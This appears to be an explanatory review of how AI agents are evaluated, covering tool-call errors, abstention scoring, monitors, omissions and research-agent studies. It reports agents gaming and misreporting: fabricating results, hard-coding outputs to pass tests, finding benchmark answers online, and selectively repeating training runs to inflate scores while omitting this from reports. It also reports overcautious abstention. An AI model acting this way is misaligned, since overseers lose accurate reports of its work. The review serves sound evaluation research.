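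They also estimated the link between each behaviour and success, controlling for the benchmark, model, task and number of messages in the run. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. The odds ratio was 0.57 for tool-use failures and 0.31 for instruction violations. For an agent with a 50% chance of success, those ratios would correspond to chances of about 36% and 24%.

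On CORE-Bench, 28.8% of runs in which the agent corrected an error succeeded, compared with 9.7% of runs without a correction, even though the second group includes runs in which the agent had nothing to correct. This doesn't mean that errors help, because an agent whose run crashes early has no time to correct anything, and stronger agents may be better at both correcting errors and solving tasks.

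Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that log analysis can't show whether fixing an error would have saved the run, because the agent might have failed later anyway. To find out, they would have had to save the state of the agent and its environment at each failure, correct the error and continue from there, which they didn't have the resources to do.

### Putting a wrong argument into a tool call

Gurram ran a similar experiment in reverse, adding an error and measuring how many more runs failed. After the agent wrote its first tool call, but before the call ran, software replaced one important argument with a wrong but valid value. For example, it changed London to Manchester in a weather request, or moved a date by 180 days. The agent then received the result of the altered call and continued. It couldn't reject the new argument, but it could notice that the result was wrong and repeat the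 call.

Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same task by the same model, for a total of 1,085 pairs across seven models. The share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In 286 pairs, the agent was wrong only when Gurram had altered the call, and in 47 it was wrong only in the normal run, so the net effect was

(286 − 47) / 1,085 ≈ 22 percentage points

with a 95% confidence interval of 18.4 to 25.5. The 47 pairs show that results also varied for other reasons, since a wrong argument is unlikely to help.

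This average includes many runs in which the altered call never ran. Gemini 2.0 Flash ran no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, so its error rate hardly changed, but it was already wrong in 94.9% of the normal runs. A robustness test that measured only the change would give this model an excellent score. For the five models with clear effects, the error rate rose by 24.6 to 36.0 points.

In 376 pairs, at least one call ran in the altered run and no call failed its schema check. Agents failed 26.3% of these tasks in the normal runs and 71.0% in the altered runs, a rise of 44.7 points. Of the 277 tasks they solved in the normal runs, they failed 186 (67%) in the altered runs. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered runs, so the 44.7-point rise describes this group and isn't a clean estimate of the alteration's effect.

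In 157 of the 286 pairs where only the altered run was wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument. The validator marks such a run wrong even if the answer is right, but this rule didn't inflate the result much. In 135 of the 157 runs, the answer also failed the validator's check of the reported values. Counting the other 22 runs as correct would lower the overall effect from 22 points to about 20.

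In 48 of the remaining failed runs, the agent left out a required call. In 39, it refused or gave up, so the user would at least have known that something had gone wrong. In 27, it fabricated a result or a completed action.

The result depended heavily on the grader. When graded by a majority vote of three LLM judges, wrong answers rose by only 2.5 points with the altered argument, and the confidence interval included zero. The judges had only the task descriptions as a reference, and they marked about two thirds of the answers wrong with or without the altered argument. When graded by a text-matching rule, wrong answers fell by 3.2 points after the change. Studies that grade answers in these ways could miss most of the harm from a wrong argument.

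The models are old, the tools are simulated, and Gurram altered only the first call, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current agents. Errors that agents make themselves may also have different effects. In this experiment, the agent had usually asked for the right city and could have noticed that the result was for another one. If an agent misread the request and asked for Manchester, the result would match its call, and the error would be harder to notice.

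### Warning the agent before a call fails

Many of the errors in Shan and colleagues' study are easier for an agent to notice. If it tries to run a file that doesn't exist, it gets an error message. The researchers traced 1,606 such cases, each starting from a failed command with a clear target, such as a file or a Python package. In 1,120 of them (69.7%), the agent eventually ran the command successfully. The median recovery took 3 steps and 22,400 tokens, but the mean was about 35,000 tokens, which suggests that a few recoveries used far more tokens than the rest.

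Shan and colleagues report that in the other 30.3% of cases, the agent continued for a median of 18 more steps without successfully retrying the command, then failed the task. The abandoned command may have caused some of these failures, but an agent already stuck on a hard issue may also be more likely to abandon commands. The researchers excluded errors in editor commands, about half of all hallucinated calls, because agents rarely repeat those commands.

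They then tested whether an earlier warning would help. They set StateMirror, their checker, to block a call if the workspace lacked something the call needed, and to tell the agent what was missing. In one run, an agent tried to run tests from a file that didn't exist. After the warning, it looked through the project's tests, found the right program for running them and went on to fix the issue.

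Agents usually repaired bad calls after a warning. In a controlled test, they repaired 95 of 100, although 7 of the replacements contained a new false assumption. In a live test, the first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

Shan and colleagues measured the effect on whole tasks using 475 runs of SWE-agent with Qwen3.8, a recent model. StateMirror had flagged a call for blocking in 79 of them (17%). The researchers replayed each of these 79 runs up to that call, blocked it, and let the agent continue. They compared the results with the original runs, in which StateMirror had only logged warnings.

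| Average per task | Warnings only logged | Warnings shown to the agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 56.0 | 52.7 | −6.0% |
| Tokens | 805,000 | 709,900 | −11.8% |
| Time | 739 seconds | 623 seconds | −15.8% |
| Issues resolved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 | None |

The agents used fewer resources but resolved the same number of issues. With only 79 tasks, a modest effect on success could have gone undetected. If the two sets of runs were independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 15 percentage points either way. The interval should be narrower because each pair of runs shares a task and its first steps, but calculating it requires the number of issues resolved in only one of the two runs, which Shan and colleagues don't report.

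In both versions of this experiment, the agent had already made the false assumption, so the experiment also doesn't compare agents that hallucinate with agents that don't. Without a warning from StateMirror, the agent would usually have received an error message a moment later, so the result suggests that an earlier and clearer message saves some work. An agent that knew the project well enough to avoid the false assumption might still resolve more issues.

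### Silent errors matter more than visible ones

The two experiments used different models, tasks and errors, so their results aren't directly comparable. The results most likely differ because of the feedback agents got after an error. A call to a missing file is a visible error, because the agent gets an error message that often identifies what is missing. The request for Manchester's weather is a silent error, because the tool returns a normal-looking result and the agent can continue without checking it.

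Gurram also tested a simple monitor that stops the agent after a second tool or schema error. Silent errors are hard to catch this way because a wrong but valid argument may not cause either kind of error. The monitor stopped 3.2% of the 374 runs in which the experiment changed an argument to a wrong but valid one, compared with 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks. A check that compared each argument with the user's request would suit these errors better. Such a check did separate altered runs from normal ones in Gurram's data, but partly because of how the experiment created the errors, so it needs a test on errors that agents make themselves.

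Visible errors can still make a run fail if the agent can't correct them, as happened with Granite 4 Small's missing brace and the argument names that Gurram's prompt left out. Format errors like these can matter as much as a silent hallucination, and fixing the harness may be the easiest way to help agents complete more tasks.

Human ratings give some further support for treating errors differently. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had experts label 841 errors in 148 agent runs and rate the impact of each. Format errors and failures to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors, and the experts rated about 44% of these as low impact. In one run, the agent mistakenly printed the first 20 characters of a list of files instead of the first 20 lines, which the experts rated as low impact. It also claimed without evidence that the list didn't seem to contain file paths,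 which they rated as high impact.

These ratings are opinions about each error's effect, since Deshpande and colleagues didn't correct the errors and run the agents again. They also added restrictions to some prompts to provoke more errors, so the mix of errors isn't typical of ordinary use. But the example shows why a simple total can mislead, because both errors add one to the count even though the false claim could have led the agent to stop looking in the right place.

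An evaluator who wants to use error counts to predict task success should therefore also record whether the agent received a sign that something was wrong and whether it corrected the error. An agent that issues ten failed commands and quickly corrects each one may well be more useful than an agent that opens the wrong patient's record once without noticing.

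## What do low error counts fail to show about performance on complex tasks?

An agent can have a low error count because it works carefully or because it attempts very little. Counts of hallucinations and format errors also leave out work the agent should have done but didn't, and they are a poor measure of the quality of the work it did. On long tasks, missing or poor work can matter more than the counted errors. In two recent studies of AI research, agents wrote working code and full reports but made little progress on the problem they were given.

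### Fewer errors from fewer attempts

Suppose two agents receive the same 100 tasks. Agent A attempts all of them, completes 70 and hallucinates in the other 30. Agent B declines 60, completes 36 and hallucinates in 4. B hallucinates in 4% of all tasks, or 10% of the tasks it attempts, compared with 30% for A, but A completes almost twice as many tasks.

To say which agent is better, an evaluator has to decide how bad an error is compared with a refusal. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary accuracy scores reward guessing, because a wrong answer costs a model no more than admitting that it doesn't know. They propose telling the model the price of an error in advance. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. If the model has probability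 p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, for example, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

We can score the two agents with the same rule if we treat each hallucinated task as a wrong answer.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | A's score | B's score |
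|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 32 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 0 |

A scores higher than B only when the penalty for each error is below about 1.3 points. With a penalty of 3 points, even an agent that declined all 100 tasks would score higher than A.

The right penalty depends on how much an error harms the people it affects, which can't be determined by measuring the agents. Someone who wants restaurant ideas might set the penalty near zero, while a hospital that checks drug doses might set it far above 3. The rule also gives no penalty for abstaining, which may suit a quiz better than a task where an agent works for six hours before giving up.

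B's lower count could also come partly from attempting fewer tasks and partly from declining the right ones. If B is the same agent as A with a filter that decides which tasks to decline, a filter that declined 60 tasks at random would leave about 28 completed tasks and 12 hallucinated ones. B's filter leaves 36 and 4. Attempting fewer tasks therefore accounts for 18 of the 26 hallucinations B avoids, and choosing tasks better than chance accounts for the other 8.

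### A monitor that mostly withheld answers

Gurram made this comparison for the monitor that stops an agent after a second tool or schema error, which leaves the user with no answer. In this test, the monitor also withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned.

On 600 tasks with GPT-4o mini, the monitor withheld 33.5% of the answers. Wrong answers, as graded by text matching, fell from 55.8% to 32.8% of tasks. Withholding the same share of answers at random would have lowered the figure to 37.1% (0.558 × 0.665), so only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from picking out wrong answers.

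Most of the monitor's benefit came from the rule about repeated errors. It stopped 139 tasks, and the model had answered 85% of them wrongly in a separate run without the monitor. The rule about numbers did worse than chance, partly because it flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures. It withheld 62 answers, but the model had answered only 24% of those tasks wrongly in the run without the monitor.

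The monitor looks worse still when the validator does the grading. It could grade 475 of the tasks, and the published counts imply these results:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 144 | 41 |
| Wrong answers | 331 | 248 |
| Withheld answers | 0 | 186 |

The monitor removed 83 wrong answers but also 103 correct ones. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would lower the score from −187 to −207. With a penalty of 3 points, it would raise the score from −849 to −703, although withholding every answer would score far higher than either.

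Some of this change is probably chance, because Gurram ran the two versions separately, and two identical runs of GPT-4o mini disagree on about 15% of labels. Still, without the monitor, the model had been wrong on 100 of the 186 tasks with withheld answers, whereas a random selection of 186 tasks would have included about 130 that it got wrong.

The result for Qwen2.5-7B shows that a fall in errors can be misleading. The monitor lowered the share of wrong answers by 24 points, slightly more than for GPT-4o mini. But it did so by withholding more than half of the answers, and withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share by about 31 points. Of the answers that remained, 29.9% were correct, compared with 44.7% without the monitor.

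The models are old and the harness left out the tool schemas, so the figures don't show how well a modern monitor would work. When Gurram added the schemas, the rule about repeated errors stopped only 2.7% of runs. Comparing any safeguard with random abstention is still useful, because withholding answers always reduces the number of wrong ones.

Instructions can also make agents abstain too often. Kapoor and colleagues found that AssistantBench's instruction not to guess made some models less accurate. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right information but withheld an answer because it was uncertain whether the information was sufficient.

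An abstention can count as an error. Agents on AssistantBench are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the harness instructions were to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the benchmark graded the explanation as an answer, which lowered their accuracy and precision.

### What the agent leaves out

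A low hallucination rate does not show that an answer is complete. Suppose a user asks for every flight under $300. The tool returns five, and the agent lists two of them with the right times and prices. The hallucination rate is zero because everything in the answer is true and supported, but the user never sees the other three flights. In the terms used for detectors, the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4. Most hallucination rates resemble precision, because graders look for faults in what the agent wrote.

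*ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of omission its own label, "undergeneration". The dataset contains answers that a model writes after a tool returns a result, and the label applies when an answer leaves out information from that result that the user's request required. For other types of hallucination, the researchers mark the words at fault. An omission has no words to mark, so a grader who checks an answer claim by claim would miss it.

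The answer's text alone can't reveal an omission. Ivanov and colleagues noticed that their incomplete answers were usually short, so a detector could have found them by length. To prevent this, they added examples that reused the incomplete answers word for word but trimmed the request and tool result so that nothing was missing.

People agreed with 97% of the undergeneration labels they checked. The disputed cases included answers that confirmed a change of settings without repeating the settings. One passage in the paper describes creating undergeneration examples by adding an unsupported sentence, which contradicts the definition. This may be a slip, given the high agreement in the human check.

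Omissions are probably harder to find in a long agent run. Ivanov and colleagues compare the answer with a result that the tool has already returned. If an agent never searches for a competing product, there is no result to compare with its market report, so an evaluator needs a separate list of what a complete report should contain. This is why Gurram's validator checks for required values as well as unsupported ones.

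Task scores can fail to separate minor failures from serious ones, just as simple error counts do. Kapoor and colleagues point out that on web benchmarks, an agent that declines to answer and an agent that leaks a user's credit card details both score zero. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong credit card.

An evaluator could multiply the number of errors of each kind by an estimate of the harm each one does, then add up the results. As with choosing a penalty for wrong answers, people would have to decide how much an error such as a leaked card number matters. Publishing the separate counts lets readers apply their own weights.

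### Code that passes its tests

Work can also contain no invented content, run correctly and still be unfinished. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared automatic tests with manual review in a small study from August 2025, *Research Update*. METR gave an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 issues from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours.

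The agent's code passed all of the maintainers' tests in 38% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of ±19 points. The researchers then reviewed 15 of its pull requests (proposed code changes) and found that none was ready to merge, including 4 that had passed the tests. The table gives the share of pull requests with each kind of problem.

| Problem | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
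|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Style, layout or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

Most of these problems would not appear in a count of hallucinations or format errors. Missing documentation and long-winded code involve no false claims. Even the layout errors differ from the format errors that evaluators of agents usually count, because the harness can parse the code and the computer can run it, although it breaks the project's style rules.

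Code that isn't ready to merge can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix the four pull requests that had passed, about a third of the 1.3 hours that maintainers had spent on an average issue. This estimate is rough, covers only four cases, and didn't come from the maintainers. The projects also had unusually high standards, and the agent's harness was basic.

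In a larger follow-up in March, METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three projects to review 296 pull requests by AI agents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI code that passed the automatic tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written pull requests that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore reports the agents' results as a share of this baseline. For example, if the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's pull requests, its score would be 50%. Without the baseline, readers might blame the agents for rejections that come from strict or inconsistent reviewing.

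### Research projects that fail through poor judgement

Longer projects require many decisions that have no single right answer, such as which experiment to run and when to abandon an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on two such projects, based on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power to write its own paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

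The agents did all the engineering without human help, and they proposed directions close to those of the original papers. But they tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or selected by hand, and they presented weak negative results as real findings. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall.

Kirgis and colleagues didn't measure hallucination or format-error rates, so we can't tell whether these runs had low counts. We can still ask whether such counts would have included the failures described in the paper.

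| What the agents did | Would an error count record it? |
|---|---|
| Treated weak evidence as a publishable finding | Perhaps, if conclusions that don't follow count as hallucinations |
| Added caveats instead of improving a poor research design | No |
| Stayed with an unpromising approach | No |
| Left more than half of the budget for model usage unspent | No |
| Ignored the limit on the paper's length | Yes, if someone checks the final format |

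The agents sent their drafts for AI review, and in dozens of rounds they never received a recommendation to accept. The reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents usually responded by adding caveats to their findings. A claim with a caveat is easier to support, so these changes could have lowered a hallucination count and made the paper more faithful to its evidence without answering the question any better.

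The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with a different model and harness, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and saw nearly all of the same failures. The harness is therefore less likely to be the cause, but two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail in this way.

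In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a narrower test by the research group Epoch AI, which asked agents to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper on that method, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time.

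On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it slowed training, and part of the gain came from outside the scope of the task. After adjusting for both, the evaluators put the figure at 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both agents nevertheless reported better scores, because they repeated almost identical training runs, whose results vary by chance, and used the better results. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, for example, the best of 10 identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. The transcripts show both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that the repeated runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol didn't mention them at all in its own.

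Many hallucination metrics would miss these reports. Each score came from a real training run, so a check that only looks for numbers missing from the tool results would pass them. Owen and Bye say that the reports "weren't directly untrue", but that they left out how little the methods helped and how much they borrowed from earlier work. To catch this, a grader would have to read the whole trajectory, notice the repeated runs and judge whether they supported the claimed improvement. Under a broad definition, that claim could be a hallucination because it doesn't follow from the evidence, but a separate label for misleading omissions would describe it better.

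Later models didn't fully solve the task, although they had probably seen the human researchers' paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the published method. It searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, but its report didn't mention the method.

Epoch AI has also tested agents on its own everyday work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

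These scores don't show how much of the remaining gap comes from hallucinations. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) thinks hallucinations explain little of it, at least for Fable 5.2. He considers the model close to a human expert at many tasks but uneven, and writes that the unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, but it fits the research studies, where the main problems were in judgement.

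### Task scores are proxies too

Error counts are still needed alongside task scores, because a score shows whether a run passed but not what went wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found that in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, agents had run into an obstacle in their environment, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file. Someone who saw only the scores might try to improve the model when the browser needed fixing.

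Reading the logs can also reveal successes that the agent didn't earn. On AssistantBench, Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent had located the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. In a customer-service benchmark, the examples that one harness gave its agent included real test questions. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs and dropped that harness from their analysis.

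Tests can also be too strict. Many coding benchmarks take their tests from real pull requests, and OpenAI points out that developers wrote those tests to check one particular change. A different solution to the same problem can therefore fail. A model that fails for this reason may still fall short of a maintainer's standards, which also cover documentation.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 had to handle a flight booking under an airline's policy. It found a loophole in the policy that got the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the benchmark marked the run as a failure.

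Anthropic makes the model, so it has an interest in this reading. The airline might not agree that the solution was better, since an agent that exploits loopholes could be useful to a customer but costly to the company that runs it. Even so, the benchmark's grade is a poor measure of what the customer got. A hallucination count would avoid this mistake because the agent presumably invented nothing, but it wouldn't show that the agent had done something clever.

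Expert review is an imperfect standard for long tasks. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The authors who graded the agents' papers knew the questions far better than an ordinary reviewer, which is a good reason to trust their verdicts more. But it would be hard to use such reviews to rank two agents of similar quality.

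### Consistency across repeated runs

A single run per task also hides how reliable an agent is. Anthropic recommends running each task several times and describes two ways to summarise the results. If an agent has probability p of completing a task, and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all of them do. If each run independently has a 75% chance of success, pass@3 is 98% and pass^3 is 42%. A programmer who can test several solutions and keep one that works may care about pass@k. A company whose agent answers customers needs it to work every time, so pass^k is more relevant.

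Two agents with the same average score can have very different reliability. For example, one agent might complete each task on 75% of attempts, while another completes the same three quarters of the tasks on every attempt and never completes the rest.

| | Average success | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 75% of the time on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| Always succeeds on 75% of the tasks | 75% | 75% | 75% |

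The second agent may be easier to use, because its owner can learn which tasks to give to a person. Evaluators should calculate pass^k for each task before averaging, because cubing the overall average of 75% would give 42% for both agents.

An evaluator has to estimate pass^k, the probability that k runs of a task all succeed, from a limited number of runs. One estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. With 6 successes in 8 runs, 20 of the 56 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 20/56, or 36%. Cubing 6/8 would give 42%, but that method overestimates pass^3 on average.

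Running each task several times can also distinguish agents with the same hallucination rate. Suppose two agents each hallucinate in 10% of their runs. The first always does so on the same tenth of the tasks, while the second is equally likely to do so on any task. After five runs of every task, the first will have hallucinated at least once on 10% of the tasks and the second on about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41). A user could avoid the first agent's hallucinations by not giving it the tasks that cause them.

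Repeated runs are expensive for long projects. Five attempts at each of Kirgis and colleagues' two questions could take up to 60 days of agent time and $30,000 of model usage, and experts would then have to review ten papers. Consistent results can also be wrong, because an agent may make the same false claim in every run.

Repeated attempts can reveal faults in the test. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. In Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, some tasks required a script but didn't specify where to save it, while the tests checked for it in only one location. An agent could write a correct script every time, save it elsewhere, and have a pass rate of zero.
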